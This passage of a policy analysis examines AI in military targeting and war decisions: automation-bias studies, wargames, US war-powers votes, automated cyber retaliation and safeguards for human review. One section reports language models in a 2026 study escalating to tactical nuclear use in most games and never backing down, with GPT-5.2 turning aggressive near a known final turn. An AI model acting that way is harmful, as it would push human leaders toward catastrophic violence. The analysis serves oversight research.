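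Officers did not trust AI more when China or Russia had also adopted it. This is mild evidence against a simple version of the argument that competition will push armed forces to cut their checks, but officers could distrust a system and still use it if they feared falling behind.

Lushenko presents these results as evidence about strategic decisions, but his scenarios don't ask officers to decide whether to resort to force. The war has already begun, and they judge a technology used in it. They also rate their trust without acting on any advice, and he acknowledges that the survey doesn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. An officer who sincerely distrusts autonomous strikes when surveyed might approve one under those conditions.

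### Changing only the time

The worry about faster decisions depends heavily on what happens when the same person has less time to review the same advice. Very few published military experiments vary only the review time. The closest evidence comes mostly from medicine, aviation and laboratory tasks.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate how much of a tissue sample consisted of tumour cells. AI advice improved their performance overall, but they abandoned correct estimates for wrong advice at a rate of 7 percent. Time pressure did not make this significantly more common, but it seemed to make the mistakes worse, because hurried experts relied more on bad advice. With only 28 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in the number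 of errors.

In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (2007), Mosier and colleagues gave professional pilots cockpit problems to diagnose. Pilots under time pressure searched for less information and made less accurate diagnoses, and time pressure did more harm when the available information conflicted. This is worrying for targeting and missile warning, where conflicting information is often the best sign that something is wrong. Officers recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 largely by comparing sources that disagreed.

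People may also rely more on automation when they are hurried, as Rice and Keller found with a target-search task in *Automation Reliance Under Time Pressure* (2009). This can be a good strategy. If someone with three seconds would identify 60 percent of targets correctly and the software would identify 90 percent, the person should usually accept the software's answer. The danger is that people keep doing this when the software is processing something unusual, or when they have more time and could do better alone.

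These results suggest that time pressure reduces people's search for evidence more reliably than it reduces their scepticism. A hurried reviewer may be just as suspicious of the software but never open the image that would confirm the suspicion. If the same holds for targeting, teaching officers to distrust AI would improve hurried reviews less than putting the contradictory evidence where they will see it. But a cockpit and a pathology laboratory differ from a targeting cell, and a commander cannot learn from these studies whether five minutes is enough.

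### Playing the president in virtual reality

Sharon Weiner, Moritz Kütt and colleagues built a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card with the president's codes. The participant plays the US president and learns that Russian missiles appear to be on their way. Advisers present three options for retaliation, with estimated deaths ranging from about 5 million to 45 million, and the participant has about 15 minutes to respond. In early trials with about 80 people, roughly 90 percent chose to launch.

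The 90 percent figure alone can't show that the time limit caused participants to launch. Testing that would require a second group with the same briefing but several hours to decide. If 90 percent of them also launched, the time limit would matter little. Participants may have launched because the briefing presented three ways to do it, or because doing nothing felt like failing at the game. A participant who didn't know that US submarines could retaliate later might also have thought this was the only chance to respond.

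The time limit was fairly generous by real-world standards, since Robert Gates said a president would have three to seven minutes to decide. But a real president would know more and would expect to live with the result.

The simulation covers a later stage than the historical false alarms. Officers dismissed the American alarms before anyone put launch options to the president, and Petrov doubted that the warning he saw was real. Participants in the Nuclear Biscuit had to decide how to respond to a warning that had already reached them. The high launch rate therefore doesn't contradict the historical record, but it suggests that a false warning would be much more dangerous once it got past the officers.

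### RAND's game about machine speed

Wargames, unlike individual experiments, can include an opponent who reacts. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, describe a game set in a future crisis in East Asia. Players commanded forces that combined people with autonomous systems and could choose how much freedom to give the machines.

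The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A machine that returns fire in seconds removes the pause a person may take to consider what the other side meant by something unexpected, and that pause gives both governments a chance to back down.

Players also put their systems on different autonomous settings to show resolve. This reason for giving up human review doesn't depend on a lack of time. In Thomas Schelling's terms, a player who hands control to a machine makes a threat more believable because he can no longer back down. A government might therefore deliberately weaken a check even with days left to negotiate.

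The RAND game is weak evidence about how often speed would lead to escalation, because it was a single game and the people who ran it had to decide how imaginary machines would behave. If they assumed that machines respond quickly and read signals badly, escalation was a likely result. The game is useful for identifying a way that speed could cause escalation, and for showing that experienced people may not anticipate it.

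### Language models in nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London replaced the human players with AI in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). The language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

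In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, although some reduced their level of violence. Payne built in accidents that could make an action more severe than the model had chosen, so not every escalation was deliberate.

In Payne's wargames, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained when the game was open-ended, and it won none of those games. When it knew that the game would end on a certain turn, it became much more aggressive and won 75 percent. The deadlines limited the number of moves but left the time for thinking about each one unchanged, so these results don't show that time pressure makes AI dangerous.

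A limit on the number of moves can cause escalation by itself. Suppose that escalating gains a player 3 points at once, but the opponent's retaliation costs 1 point on every later turn. Escalating with five turns left loses 2 points overall, while escalating with two turns left gains 1. Even a player who has a week to think before each move should therefore wait until near the end and then attack. Similarly, a ceasefire that will freeze the front lines on Friday gives both armies a reason to attack on Thursday. This incentive is different from the pressure on a commander who has only 90 seconds to read a file, where the limit is on time to think.

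Researchers could test the effect of thinking time by keeping the number of turns the same and limiting how much a model may reason before each move. If models escalated more when allowed less reasoning, that would give some support to the worry about haste, at least for machines.

The study also had only 21 games, divided among three models, so GPT-5.2's 75 percent win rate represents only a handful of wins. The models had only the information in their prompts, and a game with a winner rewards aggression in a way that a real crisis may not. Newer models have replaced all three and may behave differently.

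The results are most relevant if governments use language models as advisers. A staff that asked a model for options might receive a list that didn't include backing down. Games between models can't show whether a human leader would notice the omission.

### Distrust in experiments and approval in Gaza

The Israeli experiment seems to conflict with the reports from Gaza. Israeli personnel in the experiment were wary of AI, especially when many civilians might die. But officers in the reports said they approved names from Lavender in about 20 seconds, even though the army accepted many civilian deaths for each junior militant.

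Kahn and colleagues think it likely that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders were willing to accept. But commanders who accept a high level of uncertainty may also tell their staff not to spend long on each name, so the second claim may weaken the first.

Orders would explain much of the difference between the experiment and Gaza. Participants in the experiment said what they would approve, whereas the officers in Gaza were carrying out the army's policy. An officer can distrust software and still follow a rule requiring him to accept its output. Kahn and colleagues also argue, more generally, that if standard procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with the organisation's decision, and the operator may have no automation bias.

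Repetition may matter as well. If the errors on a list that is 90 percent accurate are scattered at random, an officer who checks 50 names a day will see at least ten correct names in a row almost every day. He may never learn which of the names he approved were mistakes. Short experiments can't reproduce how weeks of this work affect a person's attention.

The officers who spoke about Lavender presumably also felt much more vengeful than the participants, since they were working in the weeks after the Hamas attack. According to the reader's summary on Schneier's blog, participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes.

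In both the experiments and the wartime accounts, a reputation for accuracy made people more willing to act on advice, whether or not the particular advice was right. The West Point cadets listened more to an adviser that the instructions described as well tested. In Gaza, the army relaxed its checks after a sample of Lavender's names seemed to show 90 percent accuracy.

None of the experiments with individuals included a working headquarters. Participants had no lawyer to consult, no superior to answer to and no colleague who had already checked the file. A second person might catch an error, or each might check less carefully because they assume the other has looked. Refusing a strike is probably easier in an experiment than in war because it carries no risk to a career, but approving one is probably easier too because nobody is killed. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

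The experiments also miss a kind of mistake that may have mattered at Minab. Automation bias includes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Kahn and colleagues could not test for these, because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice. If nobody looked again at the school because staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, they took the lack of a warning to mean that the file was sound, rather than following a bad recommendation.

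## Whether legislatures are losing their say because of speed

Officers review targets in minutes, but a legislature usually needs days to decide on a war, so a government that must act within hours can't wait for its vote. The United States attacked Iran in June 2025, Venezuela in January 2026 and Iran again in February 2026, each time without authorisation from Congress. These attacks are a good test of whether speed is why legislatures get left out, because if it is, the government must have had too little time to ask Congress.

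### What US law requires

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and fund the armed forces, and makes the president their commander in chief. An early draft let Congress "make" war. James Madison persuaded the convention of 1787 to change the word to "declare" so that a president could repel a sudden attack, as Ruhl (2026) recounts in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*. Delegates already worried about speed. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina wanted the Senate alone to decide because he thought involving the House would make quick deliberation impractical.

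After Vietnam, the U.S. Congress tried to enforce its share of this power by passing the *War Powers Resolution* over Richard Nixon's veto in 1973. The resolution requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, and to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending them. The president must then end the fighting within 60 days of the date the report was due, unless Congress authorises it, with up to 30 more days if the troops need them to withdraw safely.

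The War Powers Resolution sets a 60-day deadline but expressly grants the president no new authority to fight, as The Cipher Brief's *Operation Midnight and the President's War Powers* points out. Presidents have been careful not to acknowledge the deadline. Between 1975 and March 2017 they sent Congress 168 reports under the resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution*. Only one, on the 1975 rescue of the crew of the merchant ship Mayaguez, cited the clause that starts the 60-day period. Courts have mostly declined to rule on disputes over the resolution.

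### When presidents say they can act alone

Justice Department lawyers under presidents of both parties have used a two-part test for operations that Congress has not authorised. The operation must serve an important national interest, and its expected "nature, scope, and duration" must fall short of war in the constitutional sense.

The first part excludes very little, since the lawyers have accepted interests such as regional stability and deterring the use of chemical weapons. The second part permits more than its wording suggests. Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, notes that the executive thinks very few uses of force are large enough to need Congress's approval in advance. *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, describes the standard as permissive against weak enemies but likely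 to bind a president much more tightly against China or Russia, because even a limited strike on either could lead to a huge war.

The second part of the test depends on what the government expects, so an optimistic forecast helps a president pass it. The single night of bombing in June 2025 fits easily, but the war that began in February 2026 does not, since it has lasted nine months and, according to Senator Tim Kaine, killed dozens of US troops. The president's lawyers could still argue that nobody expected this at the start. AI could matter here whether or not it speeds up decisions, because planning software that predicted a short, limited campaign would strengthen the legal case for bypassing Congress, even if the prediction was wrong.

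### Whether there was time for a vote

Congress can vote quickly when its leaders want to. It declared war on Japan in a day, and it authorised force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Congressional Record (2026) shows the House agreeing on 22 July to one hour of debate on a resolution to end the Iran war. The House voted the next day.

A vote takes longer if the leaders are unwilling. Under the Senate's special rules for measures to withdraw forces, a committee has ten days to report and debate can last ten hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution*. Kaine introduced such a measure on Iran on 16 June 2025 and got his vote eleven days later. A fair estimate is therefore one to three days with the leaders' support and about eleven without it.

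| Operation | Known preparation | Votes before (for limits–against) | First votes after (for limits–against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 | Years of study of the main site; eight days after Israel's first attack | None | Senate, 47–53 |
| Capture of Venezuela's president, January 2026 | Months of planning; forces ready about a month ahead | Senate, 49–51; House, 211–213 | Senate, 52–47 to proceed, then blocked; House, 215–215 |
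| War with Iran, from February 2026 | Many weeks of joint planning with Israel | The Senate vote of June 2025 | House, 212–219 |

The June 2025 strikes come closest to a real emergency. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and US bombers followed on the night of 21 June. Eight days was enough time for a vote that congressional leaders supported, but not for one under the Senate's slower procedure. On 19 June the White House announced that Donald Trump would decide within two weeks. He could have used that time to ask Congress for approval, but he ordered the attack two days later.

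In the Venezuelan case there was plenty of time to inform Congress. General Caine said that the force was ready by early December and then waited for the right conditions, including the weather. A Justice Department opinion clearing the operation was dated 23 December, eleven days before the raid. When reporters asked why Congress had not been told, Trump said that Congress tends to leak, and he did not claim that time had run out.

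The 2026 war with Iran took even longer to prepare, according to Caine's account of its first targets, and the United States chose which day to start it.

Secrecy is a better excuse than speed for all three operations, because a vote could have given Iran time to move equipment or Nicolás Maduro time to hide. But a government can hold a public vote on whether to attack and still keep the date secret. Congress authorised the Gulf War in January 1991, only days before the bombing started, and approved the invasion of Iraq in October 2002, five months before it began. Both chambers publicly debated attacking Venezuela in the last two months of 2025, and the raid still caught Maduro. Secrecy could justify keeping the plan of the raid from most members, but it hardly explains why the president never sought their permission to use force against Venezuela.

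The military probably used some AI. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites press reports that the military used Anthropic's Claude model in the Venezuelan operation and, through Maven, in the war with Iran. Faster planning should have left more time for a vote, but in all three cases the president chose to bypass Congress.

### What Congress did with its votes

Members who wanted to stop the Iran war had many chances to vote against it. By 30 April 2026 the Senate was preparing for the tenth vote of this Congress on limiting operations against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). These are the main votes on the 2026 war for which there are published counts:

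| Date | Chamber | For ending the war | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | House | 212 | 219 | Failed |
| 16 April | House | 213 | 214 | Failed |
| June | Senate | 50 | 48 | Passed |
| 23 July | House | 214 | 208 | Passed |
| 19 November | Senate | 48 | 51 | Failed |

The first House vote came five days into the war and split largely on party lines, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress Declines to Demand a Say in the Iran War*. A House resolution in April failed by a single vote, with one Republican voting "present", according to NTD's *House Votes Down Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026). In June, the Senate agreed to a resolution that the House had already passed. Defense One called this the first time both chambers had joined in rebuking Trump over the war.

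The June result was partly luck. Jewish Insider's *Senate approves House-passed Iran war powers resolution in largely symbolic move* (2026) reports that Democrats took advantage of Republican absences. House support for ending the war also grew less than the results suggest. Between March and July, votes in favour rose by only two, while votes against fell by eleven. The July count was 214 to 208, according to Jalonick's *House again passes resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026). Hours later, the Senate blocked a similar measure, according to Zengerle's *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers* (2026).

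The Senate rejected another Iran war powers measure in September, though one more Republican supported it, CBS News reported in *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*. The November vote was the first since the midterm elections, in which Republicans suffered heavy defeats tied largely to public frustration with the war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*. All but three Republican senators still backed the president.

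Party explains these votes much better than lack of time does. In the November vote recorded in Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026), 95 of the 99 senators who voted sided with the majority of their party, counting the two independents as Democrats. They had had 264 days to think about the war, more than four times the resolution's limit.

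Even the June resolution had no practical effect, and Kaine complained that the president had not complied with it. The War Powers Resolution lets Congress order a withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass without the president's signature. But in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress can't make binding decisions this way. Scott Anderson, an editor at the national security law site Lawfare, explained on its podcast that a concurrent resolution on Iran would therefore lack the force of law. A joint resolution would have that force, but the president can veto it.

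The veto makes it much harder for Congress to stop a war than to refuse to authorize one. If a president had to ask first, a majority in either chamber could turn him down. Once he has started without asking, opponents need two thirds of both chambers to override his veto, so he can keep fighting with the support of 34 of the 100 senators. In the July vote, the winning side had 214 of the 422 votes cast in the House, 68 short of the 282 needed for two thirds.

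Another difficulty, according to Deeks, is that once troops are fighting, legislators hesitate to vote for withdrawal or cut off money, because the public may see this as weak or unpatriotic. Both problems give a president a good reason to act first, however much time he has.

### How AI could still weaken the legislature

The record since 2025 doesn't rule out a larger role for AI later. AI could shorten operations, reduce the risk to troops and hide more of the military's work inside software, and each change would affect a different part of the law.

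A very short operation may be over before the 48-hour report is due, which leaves Congress nothing to stop. The Venezuelan raid took a few hours. On 8 January 2026 the Senate voted to take up a resolution on further action there. Six days later, Republicans argued that the resolution no longer qualified for the special procedure because no US forces were fighting in Venezuela. Vice President JD Vance broke the tie in their favour, which blocked the resolution.

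Faster strikes could also let a government fit a large campaign into the 60 days. AI reportedly made US forces ten times faster on the first day of the Iran war. If it had done so throughout the first 38 days, the same strikes would have taken 380 days without it. The real effect over several weeks was probably much smaller. The war also went on long after the deadline, so striking quickly did not make it short, but a government could still do enormous damage before the limit applied.

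The second way round the law depends on the word "hostilities", which the resolution does not define. When the air campaign over Libya passed 60 days in 2011, the Obama administration argued that it did not count as hostilities, partly because US forces faced little danger. In late 2025 the Trump administration reportedly made a similar argument about its strikes on suspected drug boats, because the drones took off from ships too far away for the boats' crews to attack. On this reading, replacing pilots with autonomous aircraft could let a campaign run for years without Congress's approval.

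That argument would work best against people who can't hit back. Iran could hit back, and its attacks on US bases would have made the argument hard to sustain. The argument fits cyberattacks better. Deeks quotes the law professor Matthew Waxman, who observed that if Congress's war powers exist mainly to protect American lives, cyberattacks "would barely register at all". Congress could close much of this gap by defining hostilities to include attacks that endanger only the other side.

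Secrecy about software is harder to measure. In the first days of the Iran war, Representative Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said Congress did not have enough detail to know whether a person always approved strikes. "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," he told NOTUS for its article *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, adding that he was busy and was not looking for such detail. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted classified briefings. Rob Wittman, another Republican on the committee, was confident that a person always decides.

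Rogers's remark shows how little the responsible committee knew, but he did not say the Pentagon had refused to tell him, and he seems not to have asked. In other cases the executive has resisted. Deeks reports that Congress struggled for months to see a classified policy on who approves offensive cyber operations. Members would also need help understanding what they received, and Deeks suggests technical training for their staff and new expert bodies to advise them.

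Legislators' ignorance of how AI systems such as Maven work mostly weakens their oversight of how the military fights, since they can oppose a war without that knowledge. It would matter more to decisions about going to war if the case for war rested on a classified program's assessment of an enemy's plans.

### Automated self-defence

A legislature would have no time to decide in one kind of case, when machines respond to an attack on their own. UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor* describes Deeks's later work on these responses. For example, a state might let its cyber defences respond to an attack on a military base by triggering code it had already planted in the attacker's systems, causing physical damage.

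Automated retaliation could start a war that no president or legislator had decided to begin. Officials would decide in advance which attacks deserve a response and how strong it may be. Software would then detect what looks like such an attack, work out who is responsible and strike back. The other state, or its own software, would retaliate, and the two countries could be in a conflict within minutes.

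Deeks argues that the first of these steps may amount to delegating the decision to start a war. She compares it with Eisenhower's nuclear pre-delegation, except that the delegate is a machine. The comparison is useful because it moves the legal question to an earlier date. Nobody can consult Congress during a two-second exchange, but writing, testing and switching on the software takes months or years.

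She accepts some automation. Software that only blocks an intrusion into a state's own network falls within the executive's ordinary power to repel attacks. The danger rises once the response leaves that network. Attackers often route their operations through other people's computers, so a counterattack may hit an uninvolved country. Software would also have trouble judging intent, which governments consider when deciding whether something counts as an armed attack. And a third state could imitate one rival's methods to trigger the other's automated response.

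Cyber defence systems process so much data that even a tiny error rate can be a serious problem. Tutelage, a US tool that Deeks mentions, inspects three million packets a second, or about 260 billion a day. If a system that size launched a wrongful counterattack for only one packet in a trillion, it would do so about every four days. This calculation is simplified, since no sensible designer would let a single packet trigger an attack.

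Other scholars think the fear of cyber escalation is exaggerated. They note that states have rarely escalated cyber exchanges, partly because the tools for an effective response are often not ready when needed. Deeks accepts that escalation has been rare but doubts that this will hold for highly autonomous systems, which act faster and less predictably. When she wrote in 2020, fully autonomous offensive systems were still speculative, and no such system is known to have started a war.

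A defence law that Congress passed in 2018 already lets the president and the defence secretary authorise cyber operations against Russia, China, North Korea or Iran if one of them is conducting a sustained campaign of cyberattacks on the United States. The Pentagon must report such an operation to the armed services committees within 48 hours. The government must know who is attacking before it can rely on the law, which Deeks sees as a useful limit. But she warns that two states with autonomous systems could escalate a great deal in 48 hours.

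She wants legislatures to decide first whether to accept such tools at all. Those that do should specify when and against whom the military may use them, what effects are acceptable, and hard stops that prevent escalation. They could also require that the effects be reversible. She doubts that Congress could easily extend the War Powers Resolution to cyber operations, because the president would probably veto the change. A smaller reform would send the 48-hour reports to the intelligence and foreign affairs committees as well, and extend them to operations against any state.

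Her advice to the Australian government in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine 2025) is similar. She says leaders should state clearly whether domestic law lets them delegate the use of force to machines, and by what standards. She also advises against replacing people with systems that are no more accurate, since an adversary may forgive a human mistake more readily than a machine's.

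It seems that a legislature can take part in decisions this fast only by voting in advance. But members would then give permission without knowing the crisis in which it would apply, as with an early authorisation of nuclear use. Presidents used the authorisation of September 2001 for two decades, including against groups that did not exist when Congress voted. An authorisation for automated responses should therefore expire regularly, perhaps every year, and whenever engineers substantially change the software.

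### Germany and Britain

Germany shows that a legislature can keep a strong veto without preventing the government from responding to emergencies. Its Constitutional Court has ruled that the government needs the Bundestag's consent before it sends armed forces abroad for anything other than defence. Under a 2005 law setting out the procedure, consent for small, low-intensity missions is automatic after seven days unless a party group or 5 percent of the members ask for a debate.

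Deeks notes that the German government can act first if danger is imminent but must promptly seek the Bundestag's approval. If the Bundestag refuses, the troops must come home. An American president can treat Congress's silence as consent, whereas a German government needs a vote in favor to continue.

Even the German rule does not guarantee a vote on very short operations. In February 2011 German military aircraft evacuated civilians from Libya without one. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2015 that the government had to inform the Bundestag about the mission but did not have to seek its approval, because the mission had ended before the Bundestag could have voted. If AI made other operations equally short, they could also escape a vote. The law may also not cover an exchange of cyberattacks, because it concerns deployments of armed forces.

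The British government can legally go to war without asking Parliament. In 2011 ministers acknowledged a convention that the House of Commons should have a chance to debate military action beforehand, except in an emergency. Two years later the government asked the Commons to support strikes on Syria, lost the vote and called off the strikes. The vote came only eight days after the chemical attack that had prompted it, even though Parliament had to return early from its holiday.

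In April 2018 Theresa May's government joined strikes on Syria without a vote in Parliament, a week after a chemical attack there and two days before members were due back from their Easter break. The government said it had to act quickly and protect the operation, but in 2013 a similar interval after an earlier chemical attack had been long enough to recall members. As in the United States, the executive's choice mattered more than the time available.

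In Germany and Britain, the rule for what happens without a vote seems to matter more than how fast legislators can debate. The German government had an emergency exception but still had to answer to the Bundestag, while the British convention could not bind a prime minister who decided not to follow it. France falls between the two, since its government must inform the National Assembly within three days of intervening abroad but needs a vote only to continue past four months.

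### The case for leaving it to the president

Those who want to leave presidents free to act rely largely on history. The Cipher Brief's article lists the air campaigns that Bill Clinton ordered against Serbia, Barack Obama against Libya and Trump against Syria, all without authorisation from Congress. Congress can forbid an operation or refuse to pay for it, but it usually does neither. On this view, Congress's years of tolerance are evidence of how the two branches have agreed to share the power. The arrangement is also flexible, since the president can respond to events and Congress can step in when it objects.

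The strategic argument extends Rachel Whitlark's point about nuclear deterrence to conventional war. An enemy may strike while Congress is still debating. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Harry Truman ordered air and naval support before he consulted congressional leaders. South Korea might have lost much of its remaining territory if Truman had waited even a week. A war over Taiwan could leave less time than that, and hypersonic missiles or autonomous weapons could reduce it further.

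These are good reasons to let a president respond to an attack, which most advocates of a stronger Congress already accept, but weaker reasons to let him start a war when he chooses. Korea also shows how an emergency can become a lasting excuse for not asking Congress. The war lasted three years. In the days after the first orders, Truman's advisers considered asking for a resolution but decided against it, partly because friendly leaders in Congress feared that asking would weaken the president's claim that he could act alone.

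The argument from tolerance depends on Congress staying quiet. The Cipher Brief's article itself concludes that presidents have been relying on Congress's implied support rather than on a power of their own, so Congress can withdraw that support. By June 2026 both chambers had voted to end the war, which is hard to read as implied support. The president's defenders can fairly reply that the June resolution had no legal force and that the Senate rejected another one in November.

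A rule like Germany's would preserve most of the flexibility that matters. A president could respond at once to an attack, but the operation would have to stop within, say, ten days unless Congress voted to continue it. The rule would have made no difference to the strikes of June 2025 or the raid on Venezuela, which were over in hours. But on 10 March 2026, ten days into the war against Iran, the president would have needed a majority in both chambers, instead of just the third of one chamber needed to sustain a veto. He might well have won, because members voted closely along party lines.

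## Safeguards meant to keep review meaningful

Rules can protect review by giving reviewers more time, sending them fewer targets or requiring a second opinion. They can also move part of the review to before an operation, when lawyers set limits, or after it, when investigators check records.

| Safeguard | Check it mainly protects | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time, or a pause | Legal review and command approval | The minimum for each target, or hours to days for a pause |
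| Cap on targets per reviewer | Legal review and vetting | None until reviewers reach the cap, then a queue |
| Second officer or non-AI source | Command approval | Minutes if the source is at hand, otherwise hours or more |
| Limits approved in advance | Legal review, and legislatures that vote on the limits | Weeks or months beforehand, almost none during the operation |
| Logs, incident records and expiry dates | Oversight by senior commanders and legislatures | Almost none during the operation, staff hours afterwards |

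### More time

A minimum review time would stop anyone from approving a target until, for example, a lawyer and an intelligence officer had each had the file for 30 minutes. This would also limit the number of targets approved each day. By the workload formula used earlier, a hypothetical staff of 20 reviewers on duty around the clock could handle 480 targets a day. US forces struck an average of about 340 a day over the first 38 days in Iran. They would have exceeded the limit only on the opening day, and planners had probably prepared most of that day's targets long before.

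A commander could also pause a group of strikes, such as those on sites with no recent satellite image, until analysts had compared new images with the files. If this affected one target in ten, it would delay about 34 strikes a day at the average pace in Iran, without affecting the other 306.

Software can enforce a minimum review time, but an officer may open the file, answer messages instead of reading it, and approve the strike when the time is up. The minimum may also become the norm, so that a lawyer who needs 50 minutes for a hard case looks slow.

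The evidence for a minimum review time is indirect. Pilots in an experiment searched for less information when they were hurried, which suggests that extra time helps people who use it to search. The experiment doesn't show how long the review of a target should take. In Gaza, the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name was checking only that the target was a man. Ten more minutes would have achieved little unless he also had to examine the raw intelligence.

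### Fewer targets

A cap on targets per reviewer deals directly with induced time pressure. American medical laboratories have had a similar cap on slides for decades. Staff who screen cervical smears for cancer may examine at most 100 slides a day and must spend at least eight hours on that many, or just under five minutes a slide. Congress called for limits in 1988, after press reports that overworked screeners were missing cancers. Reviewing targets is similar in some ways, because the mistakes are rare and easy to miss after hours of looking at files with nothing wrong.

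Automation has since loosened the laboratory cap. If a machine selects the parts of a slide that most need attention and the screener looks only at those, the slide counts as half, so one person may screen up to 200 a day. A military could make the same adjustment for files that AI has prepared. That would be reasonable if the software selected the right evidence, but dangerous if it left out important evidence.

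A cap causes no delay until the staff reach it, but then targets pile up. If software nominates 500 targets a day and the cap allows 300, the queue will reach 1,000 after five days, and a new target will wait more than three days for review. Commanders therefore also need a way to discard low-priority nominations, or they will come under pressure to lift the cap.

Militaries could also get round a cap on targets per reviewer by changing what counts as a target. A compound of 12 buildings might count as one target or 12. They could also add reviewers who lack the training to find anything. The argument for a cap rests mostly on arithmetic and on organisations' tendency to use every saving to do more. The laboratory rule shows that a cap is workable, but not how many wrongful strikes one would prevent.

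### A second opinion

The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a 2026 House bill, would for its first five years require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*. This is a stronger safeguard than having a second officer sign off from the same screen.

The value of checking targets against a second source depends on how independent that source is. Suppose software nominates 100 targets, 10 of them wrong, and the second source exposes 60 percent of the errors without casting doubt on any correct target. Staff drop six targets, which leaves four mistakes among 94. But if five of the 10 errors come from an outdated map that the second source also relies on, it exposes only three of the other five, and seven mistakes remain among 97.

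A non-AI source isn't necessarily independent. People kept the faulty record behind the Minab strike by hand, so staff who checked an AI-nominated target against it would have confirmed the error. It is also unclear what would count as non-AI. Raw drone video presumably would, but software may have chosen which two minutes the analyst sees, and a language model may have drafted the intelligence report.

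A better rule would require a source that wasn't used in the original nomination and is recent enough for the kind of target. An analyst could meet this requirement in minutes if a current image were on file, but might need hours if a drone or satellite had to collect one.

The best evidence for requiring officers to check a warning against separate sensor data comes from the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which officers caught that way. The evidence for requiring a second officer's agreement is weaker. The second officer may agree out of caution if the first writes his performance report, and the same problem arises when a nuclear launch requires a second official's consent.

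### Limits approved in advance

People who can't review each shot can still decide beforehand what a system may do. They can limit what kinds of targets it may attack, where and when it may operate, and how many times it may fire before someone has to check again. A ship's crew relies on this kind of advance review when it sets its guns to fire automatically at incoming missiles.

The limit on shots is useful because software errors often share a cause. If a system made random mistakes 2 percent of the time, stopping it after every five attacks would not by itself change that rate. But if a fault made it mistake every bus at dusk for an armoured vehicle, a five-shot limit would stop it after five buses at most.

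Advance approval becomes a formality when it is so broad that it excludes almost nothing, or when conditions have since changed. The Patriot missile system that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 had approved settings, but a British inquiry found that its criteria for recognising an enemy missile were too broad for the threat Iraq posed. Ships have used automatic defences for decades, so advance limits are clearly practical, but they can fail without anyone noticing until the system fires.

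As with prepared nuclear strike options, someone still has to confirm at the time that the circumstances match those the lawyers had in mind. An automated response to a cyberattack may leave no time for that check, so its limits need to be much narrower.

### Records and expiry dates

Records of strike decisions can help protect people from later strikes, though not those already hit, and they give senior commanders and legislators something specific to ask about. Software can create most of these records automatically, so they take almost no time from the people approving strikes.

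Auditing a random sample of strikes afterward keeps the work manageable. If 3 percent of 10,000 strikes were mistakes, a random audit of 100 would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. At four hours per strike, the audit would take ten people a week. Investigating only the strikes that make the news can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many mistakes went unreported.

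Airports also test their screeners on the job. Screening software occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag and records whether the screener notices it. A headquarters could plant false target nominations in the same way, although it would need a very reliable way to withdraw each one before anyone fired. The share of false nominations that reviewers caught would be better evidence that the check works than the length of their reviews.

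Logs and investigations are meaningful checks only if someone reads the logs and the findings reach the people still choosing targets. Central Command kept the report on the Minab strike to itself for months. An audit office is more likely to bring about change if it is outside the command it examines and has a deadline for reporting.

Authority that lapses unless someone renews it forces a new decision. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit is weak because presidents can avoid acknowledging it. An expiry date is harder to ignore if funding or a software permission stops automatically. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that Senate Republicans were warming in early December 2026 to a Democratic proposal that could block funding for offensive operations against Iran. But renewal can also become routine, particularly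 if the people asking for it write the only assessment of how the authority has worked.

### Two safeguards and two targets

The same rules can affect dynamic and deliberate targets very differently. Suppose a headquarters requires that a lawyer have at least five minutes with each file, and that staff confirm every AI nomination with a source that no AI system has processed.

At 10.00 the software identifies a truck as a rocket launcher, which staff expect to drive off at 10.10. An aircraft needs three minutes to get into position and hit it. Checking the no-strike list and passing the order take a minute each. The lawyer is entitled to all of the remaining five minutes, so staff can also have an analyst examine unprocessed drone video only if the analyst works while the lawyer reads. If the nearest drone is eight minutes away, they have to let the truck go or make an exception.

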